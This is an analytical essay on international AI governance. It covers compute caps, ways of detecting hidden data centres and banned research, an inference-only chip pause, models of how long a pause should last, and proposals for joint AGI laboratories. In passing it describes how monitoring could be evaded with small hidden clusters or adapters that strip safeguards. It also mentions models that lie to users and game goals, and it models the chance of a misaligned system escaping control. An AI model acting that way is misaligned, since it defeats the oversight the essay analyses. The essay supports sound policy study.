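| Site (H100 equivalents) | Reaches the 10²⁴ cap after | Matches Grok 4's estimated training compute after | Detection from above |
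|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Works |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | No distinctive outward sign |

Satellite images can reveal larger data centres by their cooling equipment, which is unusual on buildings of that size. Smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. One classifier of satellite images identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 chips) and missed all four below that size.

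Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. One estimate is that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to check. Above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 chips, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other commercial customers use that much power. Investigators would also learn less about small sites from documents and whistleblowers, because fewer people work there.

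The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Sites of any size would be harder to find if a state tried to hide them.

The table suggests that frontier training is currently hard to hide. A site small enough to escape notice would need many years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and a site able to do it in months would be large enough to detect. But hiding gets easier as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as Grok 4 would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years. A thousand hidden chips could then train it in 24 days.

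These times are only a rough guide to breakout time. A violator would also need time to prepare data and refine the model, but it could save time by starting from the best permitted model and using it to help with the research. A halt at a higher level of capability therefore leaves less warning. Gan adds that cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. As breakout time shortens, the monitoring has to become faster and probably more expensive.

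Even known sites would need inspectors or instruments there all the time, because the largest could exceed the cap within hours.

### Research that needs only a few chips

Forbidden research is harder to detect than forbidden training because it can require so few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring, and the paper identifies no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

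Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones work. If large clusters are monitored, inspectors can check each training run on them for methods developed after the agreement. A secret group could still make discoveries, but it would struggle to use them at scale.

Making the research illegal would also drive away many of the few people who can do it. The paper guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative.

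The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking research. Whistleblowers and intelligence would probably work best for finding secret projects, according to the paper. For known organisations, it favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do, with human inspectors looking only when the software flags something. This would expose far less of their work than whole-lab inspection, although the paper also includes full-time auditors inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but they work for the same government that licenses the plant.

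Automation of AI research would weaken many of these checks. Whistleblowing works because many people know what a laboratory is doing. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If AI systems did most of the work, a secret project would need far fewer people, and perhaps only chips. One advantage of automation, according to the paper, is that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when applied to AI systems than to people, but this helps only on chips the inspectors know about. According to the paper, secret data centres are the hardest part of the problem, and it is uncertain how easily states could verify a research ban.

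### How ready the methods are

| Method | State in 2026 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | In use in other fields | Baker and colleagues: little preparation |
| Whole-lab inspection | Proposed; company logs already exist | Choussat and Khoja: no new technology, quick once governments agree |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Proposed; outside estimates of ownership exist | *How to Catch a GPU*: no date, but technically sufficient now |
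| Satellite search for large sites | Exists | Usable now above about 10,000 chips |
| Network taps, sensors and repeated work | Prototype | Harack and colleagues: perhaps several months for the devices |
| Security features in current chips | On sale; in limited use for confidential tests | Harack and colleagues: possibly a quick start |
| New security features in chips | Proposed | Harack and colleagues: several years |
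| AI review of code for banned research | Proposed; similar tools look for bugs | *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*: no date |

Baker and colleagues are less confident than Harack and colleagues about the security features in current chips. They think determined attackers could probably get past these features, and that fixing the flaws might require replacing the hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues prefer separate devices that technicians could add to existing data centres, though precise measurement might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

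The estimate of several months for such devices assumed a focused effort. A year later, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described the progress. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a pilot system that repeats computations and taps the network on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing was running a test site on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo markets itself as a builder of these tools and has an interest in their success, but it does not claim they are ready. It says the tools' developers still need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, such as that a set of chips is only running inference.

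Harack and colleagues allowed five years of serious effort for verifying rules on data centres. That effort had hardly begun by early 2025, when Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no work. The grants they list for verification hardware total $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025.

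## A ten-year pause and what the time would buy

Verification is hard partly because the same chip can run an existing model or train a new one. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how to separate the two uses, as the magazine Nautilus reported. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones, and governments would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint published in English, that such a pause could last a decade or more.

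Loss of control would be less likely during a ten-year pause, because nobody would be building much more capable systems. The danger would return afterwards unless people had used the time to learn how to control such systems.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

Training changes a model's weights, whereas inference leaves them fixed. Inference-only chips would restrict the operations that training needs, so even a large number would be of little use for building a new frontier model. An AI system could not use them to train its successor either. Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the chips could also be limited to approved models that had passed safety standards.

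Chips that go further than this already exist. Taalas, a Canadian company, builds a model's weights permanently into the silicon. Its first product contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. *Hardwired*, an article about the company, notes that nobody has published an independent test. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 of these chips.

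The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, which makes AI chips that are each tied to one model. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many businesses will want these chips, because a chip and its model both become worthless when a better model appears. A pause would weaken that objection, since no better models would appear while it lasted. It would also leave the same few companies owning the best models for years. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn in Mint that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Whoever decided which models to approve would also have considerable power.

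People can still change the behaviour of a model hardwired into a chip. The Taalas chip has memory for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a finished model. Someone would have to train the adapter on another chip, but this takes far less computing than training a new model. A hardwired pause would therefore need rules about adapters, especially if people could use them to remove a model's safeguards.

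### Retiring the old chips

Inference-only chips would take time to produce in large numbers, and in the meantime governments would have to register and check existing chips. Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, thinks they could find the vast majority, because companies keep records of making, buying and selling such expensive equipment and claim tax deductions for it. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three methods, and its author would need at least one to work to be confident that the checks would slow training substantially. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of a chip's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or recompute its outputs so precisely that almost no hidden data could leave. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

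Governments might be able to start a pause without waiting for the chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could, with almost no preparation, order American companies to stop improving their frontier models, and later replace the order with better rules. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that also wrote a detailed plan for an international pause.

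Fithian is optimistic mainly because a violation would have to be large. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He says China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. Going well beyond Astra would take still more chips, and their owner would have to convince inspectors for months that the chips were being used for something else.

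Training runs would become easier to hide as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, repeating Astra's training in the same time would take about 3,000 of the same chips after five years and 100 after ten. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would take about 400 after five years and two after ten. The requirement would stay above 10,000 chips, roughly the size of site that satellites can find, only if methods improved by no more than 26% a year over the decade.

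That is much slower than published estimates of past progress, though progress might slow if nobody could do larger training runs. The op-ed acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on this pace, but it doesn't propose a ban on research like the one in MIRI's draft. A ten-year pause would therefore depend heavily on retiring the old chips, because a small hidden stock would become more useful every year.

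### Two governments that both want to stop

The working paper covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other has paused. They don't have to trust each other. If one refused, Fithian says, other countries could slow it down by denying it equipment, but forcing a superpower to pause would be much harder than agreeing on a pause.

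In late 2026 neither government met this condition. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. President Xi had just promoted a Chinese-led open-source AI network to developing countries. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part of the plan, but that a serious AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could change it quickly.

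Even if both governments agreed, each would be tempted to cheat. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that a country that cheats gains an advantage now but loses the benefits of cooperation later, so adequate monitoring could leave a cheater worse off. They admit that leaders may not be patient enough for this to hold.

Gan models how long both sides would keep cooperating. In his example, a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if the leader had stopped. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, catching up would take less than six months after two years of pausing. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation was worth. This limit rises to about 26 months if both sides commit to verified safety research, and to about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation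 isn't worthwhile even at the start.

These limits are far below ten years, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. The hardwired pause would stop the growth in chips that can train AI models. If the follower's computing power for research stayed constant, Gan's equations imply that it would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it started early or late in the pause. Better methods would shorten that time, and the payoffs in his example are assumed. Even so, the model gives a good reason to control the production of chips as well as their use.

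### What would have to be true before it ended

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until building more advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a years-long record of successfully solving problems.
- Experts agree that there are effective methods for aligning superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
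- A single AI project, under global monitoring, is proceeding with due caution.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment, concentrated power or the risk of war. The authors say the details are open to debate, and they don't specify how long a record would need to be or who would judge it.

They think the halt might need to last decades because alignment is probably difficult and it is hard to know whether a solution works. In their view, a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably need years to deal with the other dangers. They also prefer to prepare for a long halt because leaders could end it early if the problems proved easier than expected.

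Conditions like these have little precedent. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose had been achieved and the whole treaty would end. He rated possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by how well they track the real risk, how easily the parties could verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states and whether earlier treaties used them. The table gives four of the seven types he rated.

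| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Leaves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety tracks the risk best, but it is the hardest of the four to verify. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A government could therefore meet a condition based on the first test and still release a system whose protections the public could defeat within days.

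Companies that wanted the pause to end would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition for ending it, whether or not they had made AI safer. Others might want the pause to continue, and Finke notes that they could deliberately cause AI incidents to prolong it.

His own proposal is a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the parties could not accept the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. States might find this easier to sign than an open-ended halt, but it could expire before alignment is solved.

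### A race between a solution and a collapse

A simple model shows how much the length of a pause matters. Suppose that each year researchers have a constant chance *h* of solving alignment, and the regime has a constant chance *c* of collapsing. The probability that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(h+c)t). Multiplying this by *h* and adding up over the first *T* years gives the chance that a solution comes before a collapse:

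chance of success = h/(h+c) × (1 − e^(−(h+c)T))

The rates in the table are illustrative, as nobody has measured either of them.

| Length of pause | h = 5%, c = 5% | h = 10%, c = 5% | h = 5%, c = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 35% | 21% |
| 10 years | 32% | 52% | 35% |
| 20 years | 43% | 63% | 52% |
| 30 years | 48% | 66% | 60% |
| No limit | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If the annual rates of finding a solution and of the regime collapsing are both 5%, a ten-year pause has about a 32% chance of producing a solution. The regime has the same chance of collapsing first, and a 37% chance of still being in place after ten years with the problem unsolved. In that last case, a fixed end date would do harm because the parties would lift the limits too early, while the regime was still working.

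Without a pause, if superintelligence were two years away, the same research would have a 10% chance of succeeding in time. A ten-year pause would roughly triple that chance, but the research would still be more likely to fail than succeed.

Doubling the research rate raises the ten-year chance of success from 32% to 52%, while halving the risk of collapse raises it only to 35%. Without a time limit, the two changes have the same effect. A short pause therefore gains most from faster safety research, while a pause of several decades also has to be politically durable. However long the pause lasts, the chance of success cannot exceed h/(h+c), where h is the research rate and c is the rate of collapse. If the two rates are equal, that limit is 50%.

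In the model, alignment is either solved or not, so partial progress doesn't reduce the risk. Gan instead assumes that each month of safety research makes every later system less dangerous. In his calibration, a rapid advance from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A year's pause at the start lowers that to about 40%. By the same arithmetic, a second year would lower it to about 16%, ignoring any danger from models already in use. The 75% and 40% come from judgments in an example by the AI Futures Project.

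On those assumptions, a few years would achieve a great deal and a decade might be unnecessary. Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough, so they evidently expect research to reduce the danger much more slowly. How long a pause should be depends mostly on how quickly research would reduce the danger, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

### Research with models that have stopped improving

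One objection to any pause is that researchers can't learn to align advanced AI without advanced AI to study. The people who drafted the treaty expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, which lends this objection some support. If they are right, researchers could build the years-long record that the treaty asks for by working on weaker models, and still have methods that fail on a superintelligence.

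They argue against learning from the more advanced systems because people might not survive the first failure. They also think existing models pose plenty of unsolved problems. People can still trick these models into producing forbidden output, and some models lie to users or find unintended shortcuts to their goals, although developers have tried hard to prevent it. This seems a good case for starting with the models that already exist. But it suggests that the research rate *h* would fall once researchers had solved the problems they could find in those models.

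A later pause would give researchers better models to study. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research.

AI might also do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues mention that this was the aim of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team and is a focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. They accept that it could work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones would increase the risk. The early systems may also be untrustworthy and uncontrollable.

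Those are mainly reasons not to build AIs that are better at research, and they are weaker reasons not to use the models people already have. A pause could still allow automated research with existing models, and if that research doubled *h*, it would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points in the example above.

A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produces an honest model usually has to train a model with it, and inference-only chips can't do that. Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest internationally governed sites where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared work. Researchers could also use the smaller training runs that the draft treaty permits.

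The other difficulty is that a model able to do good alignment research could probably also improve AI in general. Scher and colleagues say that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference as well as training. Barnett describes two such controls: detecting forbidden work and letting chips run only approved models. Inference-only chips could help with the second. However, an approved model useful for safety research could still help someone design its successor, so inspectors would have to monitor what people asked it to do.

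### The jump when the limits come off

In 2023, a group of people who thought AI might be extremely dangerous debated whether to pause its development. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, reports that none of them defended the simple six-month pause that thousands of people had called for in an open letter. One reason was compute (or hardware) overhang. A pause would slow progress in methods a little, but chips would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the better hardware, and AI would advance in one jump instead of many small steps. Small steps are safer because people can find and fix problems while systems are still relatively weak.

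Overhang is a serious problem for a long pause that restricts only the use of chips. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. The hardwired pause largely avoids this, because the world would have fewer training-capable chips at the end than at the start. There would still be some jump when the pause ended, since chip factories, power supplies and data centres would still exist and manufacturers could return to the old designs.

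Ideas for making AI more efficient could also accumulate. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, developers could do with one operation what had taken 59,000, though a pause would probably slow that progress. A research ban would slow it further but could also delay some safety work. Finke adds that if companies expected an agreement to expire on a known date, they would spend its last years preparing for the expiry.

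He recommends raising the compute limit gradually instead of removing it all at once. If governments raised the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP threefold every year, legal training runs would take almost six years to reach the estimated size of Grok 4's. Developers could test each generation before building the next. The regime would have to keep working while governments relaxed it, so monitoring would have to last longer than the pause.

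A pause might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite pause* distinguishes moratoriums that governments soon lifted, such as the voluntary halt to research on recombinant DNA in 1974, from others that became permanent bans. Its author thinks an indefinite AI pause would be much worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the expected jump when it ends, and the harder it may be for any government to take responsibility for allowing that jump. Under MIRI's draft, either leading government could also veto relaxing the pause.

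### What waiting would cost

People could keep using existing models during a pause, but they would miss the benefits of better ones, including medical advances. Gan cites work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several economists on weighing such benefits against the risk, but leaves the question out of his own model.

About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so roughly 7% of those now living would die during a ten-year pause. If safe superintelligence would have saved them all, which is a very generous assumption, and the risk of extinction without a pause is 30%, then a pause is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers that risk below about 25%. If solving alignment removed the risk, a pause that raised the chance of a timely solution from 10% to 32% would lower the risk of extinction from 30% to about 23%, only just enough to justify it. The case for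 waiting becomes much stronger if AI would save fewer lives. It also becomes much stronger if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only postpone their benefits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause for other reasons. In a post of 30 November 2026, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. He did propose a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

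In the simple model, a 90-day pause has about a 1% chance of producing a solution to alignment when both rates are 5%, and about 2% when research goes twice as fast. A pause that short could give people time to test a particular model and fix known faults. It makes sense if Amodei is right that developers can make each generation safe as they go, but it would do little if alignment requires years of new research.

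## A single international project instead of a ban

Governments could set up a joint project, a single internationally governed laboratory, and ban training of the most advanced AI everywhere else. The idea resembles the 1946 American proposal for international ownership of atomic energy. Its supporters hope it would keep research going and give states a reason to accept the ban.

A joint project needs most of the same enforcement measures as a ban. If companies elsewhere could train equally powerful models, the project would have to race them, so governments would still have to cap training and track chips. The project differs from a ban in what members get for complying and in what its laboratory builds.

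### One laboratory with a safety mandate

Miotti, who drafted the 2023 treaty for a global compute cap, also co-wrote *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). The paper proposes a consortium whose laboratory would be the only one allowed to train models above a set limit. It suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft. Member governments would order cloud-computing firms to block larger runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also track AI chips and deny them to countries outside the consortium. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, would stay legal.

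The consortium's scientists would start at about the level of GPT-4, a leading model of the time, and look for equally capable designs that were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global compute cap, so that it could do this research without being drawn into a race.

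The laboratory might be in a neutral country such as Singapore and would have no connection to the internet. Its staff would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and face prison for leaking secrets. Members would share the results, starting with scientific advances from narrow AI, which cost almost nothing to copy. Any country could join the ban and receive these benefits, but only a small, vetted group would do the most advanced research. The paper contains no voting rules and leaves political feasibility aside, so it does not specify who would decide that a model was safe.

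### A company that governments own

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, treats it as a useful model alongside the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. The paper cites Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Satellites are an easier case than AGI, though, because they can't be copied onto a disk the way an AI model can.

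MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he describes the treaty's details as almost certainly wrong. It would have nine founding members. Five are English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. China could buy shares and join later, but MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to do the work.

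The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed to stop frontier training would receive 10%, half of it split equally and half by population. Governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only governments would vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would take a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block any of these steps by itself but would need the consent of five other founders to take one.

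The founders would encrypt the model weights and divide the pieces among themselves, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. These measures are meant to stop the American government from seizing the project once it had built AGI. The encryption works best while a model is in storage, because chips need the weights in readable form to run it. Once the founders had approved a model's use, they would depend on security features inside the hardware, which Baker and colleagues doubt would stop determined attackers.

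Countries that stopped frontier training without joining the project would get cheap but restricted access to its models, the right to trade AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

### A shared laboratory without a monopoly

European proposals for a "CERN for AI" are more modest. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), proposes giving a new institute €30 billion to €35 billion over three years to make AI trustworthy. The institute would be as open as it responsibly could be, with security where necessary, and its governance would aim to balance quick decisions against oversight. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a later report by the same think tank, describes the institute as a pioneer in trustworthy general-purpose AI that could transform Europe's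 technology industry.

CERN rests on a treaty and takes only public money, and each member state appoints a scientific and a political delegate to its governing council. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science Business, reports that a network of European AI laboratories counts these features among the reasons for CERN's success. The article argues that the European Union's own AI initiatives are nothing like CERN.

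An institute can be a pioneer only if others keep building AI too. It might make useful discoveries about safety, but the race would continue unchanged, so the institute is not a joint project in the sense that matters here.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues more generally that the versions of a joint project governments might accept would do little for safety, and that the versions that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It argues that safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research, and proposes starting with a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an inspection agency like the UN's nuclear agency. Forethought in effect replies that political attitudes can change suddenly, and that leaders who then wanted a project would need a good design ready.

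### Joining, checking and leaving

Under a halt, members give up better AI in return for safety and continued use of existing models. A joint project also offers them a share in the more advanced AI it builds. The Intelsat plan would give the United States shared costs, foreign talent, a secure chip supply and a majority of the votes, whereas Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would give up the American lead. Allies could also put pressure on the United States by withholding chipmaking machines or starting a rival effort, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought thinks such threats would be believable mainly if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, and that they probably won't expect one.

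China would have much less reason to join a company in which Washington could usually outvote everyone else. Without China, the plan would not count as strong coordination, which has to bind both the United States and China. MAGIC comes closer in theory, because its designers suggest that the two countries could champion it together.

A joint project that would remove less risk than a halt can match it only by being more likely to happen. In the earlier illustration, the risk is 30% without a regime and 10% under a halt, and the halt has a 10% chance of happening, so proposing it lowers the total risk by two percentage points. A joint project that would leave a 20% risk would need a 20% chance of happening to achieve the same reduction.

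Checking outsiders is equally hard under a ban and a joint project, since inspectors have to find the same hidden chips. Members of a joint project would have the advantage of placing their own people inside the only legal laboratory. But that laboratory might also hold the kind of model a ban is meant to prevent, one so dangerous that, according to Barnett, governments would have to monitor inference too.

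A joint project also changes what a departing member can take with it. A country that broke out of a halt would still have to train a new model, which gives others some time to respond. A host country that seized a joint project's finished model could use it as soon as it broke the encryption. Scientists would also take home what they knew. MAGIC would bind them with secrecy agreements and bar them from similar work afterwards, but a government that had left would have little reason to enforce either against its own citizens.

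### What the project itself might build

The strongest argument for a joint project is that a real monopoly would reduce racing, because the developer could slow down or stop without a competitor overtaking it. This would lower the risk of losing control of AI only if the project used the extra time well and could tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can build AI safely yet. It says an international team of alchemists could no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist could. The MAGIC proposal partly answers this, because the consortium would stop if it could not prove its models safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for the safer designs they hope to find. If nobody found any, a consortium that obeyed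 its own rules would halt development but keep its laboratory. Its staff and member governments would still stand to gain prestige and money if the next model were declared safe.

Centralisation might also slow the research. Hausenloy and colleagues say that several different groups would probably make faster progress, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though it would be harder to secure than a single one. They add that if a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model leaked, it could make the largest existing models much more capable.

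The earlier model of a pause can show what is at stake. In that example, a ten-year halt had a 5% chance each year of solving alignment and a 5% chance each year of collapse, which gave a 32% chance of a solution in time. Suppose a joint project doubled the research rate to 10% by working with more advanced models, but also had a yearly chance *m* of building a misaligned system that escaped control. Over ten years:

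chance of a solution = h/(h+c+m) × (1 − e^(−10(h+c+m)))

Replacing the *h* in the numerator with *m* gives the chance of an escape. The comparison then depends on *q*, the chance of catastrophe if the regime ends with alignment unsolved. With *m* at 5%, the project is the safer choice when 0.216 + 0.352*q* is less than 0.684*q*, so when *q* is above about 65%. All the rates are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of a misaligned escape | Solved within ten years | Escape within ten years | Project safer than halt if *q* is above |
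|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 47% | 12% | 43% |
| 5% | 43% | 22% | 65% |
| 10% | 37% | 37% | 88% |

People who expect an ordinary race to end in disaster have the most reason to accept the danger of a single project. But many of them, including MIRI's researchers, expect that disaster because they think alignment is very hard, which is also a reason to expect a high *m*. The case for a project is therefore strongest for people who worry much more about companies racing than about the technology itself.

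The designs differ greatly in how much of this danger they allow. MAGIC would keep its models at existing levels until it has proof. Forethought would fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen and would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it for a lead large enough to let the project stop and start as needed. He thinks pauses of even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Gan's figures imply that a three-month pause at the start of a rapid advance would lower the risk only from 75% to about 66%.

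### Theft and attack

A joint project would hold the most dangerous model weights in the world, whereas a ban would create no new weights to steal. The risk of misuse by terrorists or rogue states would therefore depend heavily on the project's security. In a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader guessed that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this might be enough to make the idea unworkable.

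Forethought grants that more participating countries could make secrets harder to keep than in a purely American project, but expects an international project to be more secure than private companies. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example because Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, even though the public didn't know about it.

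The risk of war depends on who is left out. If the United States and China shared one laboratory and could both see its work, neither would need to strike first for fear of the other's secret progress. A project of the United States and eight allies would give China as much reason to fear for its security as a purely American one, and possibly more, because the group's lead could be larger. Forethought lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats other countries might make if the United States built AGI alone, and China could make the same threats against the nine countries.

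Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines a merger of all Western efforts. Pooling computing power would give the West a larger lead, and so more room to slow down later, but China might respond by racing harder. Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell which effect would be greater.

### Who holds the power

Any system for restricting AI development gives someone the power to forbid it. Governments could abuse chip registers, files on researchers and model approvals to suppress rivals or protect favoured companies, and some probably would. But any AI they misused would be roughly what exists now.

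A joint project has that power and also owns the only advanced AI. The danger grows if its safety research succeeds, because a superintelligence that reliably follows instructions is far more useful to a would-be dictator than one that doesn't. Barnett and Scher did not rate the risk of lock-in from a multinational project, but if the project's checks held, the risk would plausibly fall between the "mid" they gave a halt and the "high" they gave an American national project.

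Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is a safer owner than any single country, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand safeguards, and because few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. This is a reasonable account of how the founders would behave while drafting the treaty, but it is less convincing for ten years later, when one member might have half the data centres and most of the votes. MacAskill himself names concentration of power among his main doubts about a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies.

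Hadshar and Davidson give more weight to the risk of concentrated power. They think it very unclear whether one Western project would be better than several, but tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would raise that risk. So within one small research organisation, the case for a multinational project looks good if the alternative is an American government monopoly, but much weaker if the alternative is several competing companies that governments regulate well.

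Countries outside the project also worry about being shut out. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* predicts that the first powers to build superintelligence will bar everyone else from building it, by force if necessary, and compares this to the nuclear powers' treaties against proliferation. The excluded countries would bear the risk and might get limited funding and technology in exchange. Forethought's proposal to give cooperative countries 10% of the shares responds to this, though those countries could do little if the majority shareholders stopped paying them.

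The draft treaty is supposed to be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, whoever controlled the AI might be able to dictate the terms.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes spreading ownership without a monopoly. One or more companies would build AGI under government rules, with shareholders from many countries and protection against expropriation. This would be simpler to set up than a single international project, particularly if AGI is near, but competing companies would still have reason to race.

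### A halt first and a laboratory later

Some plans begin with a halt and allow a joint project later. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project at present because nobody, including an international body, would know how to align advanced AI. But their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a cautious, globally monitored project, which could build on whatever alignment research had achieved by then.

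This order avoids the alchemists' problem, or at least postpones it until there is better evidence. Governments would still have to decide who controls the project. It would need an exemption from the training limits to show that it was cautious, so they would have to settle its membership, voting and security while the halt was still in force. Either the United States or China could refuse. Finke's ratings also suggest that the step would be unusual and would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

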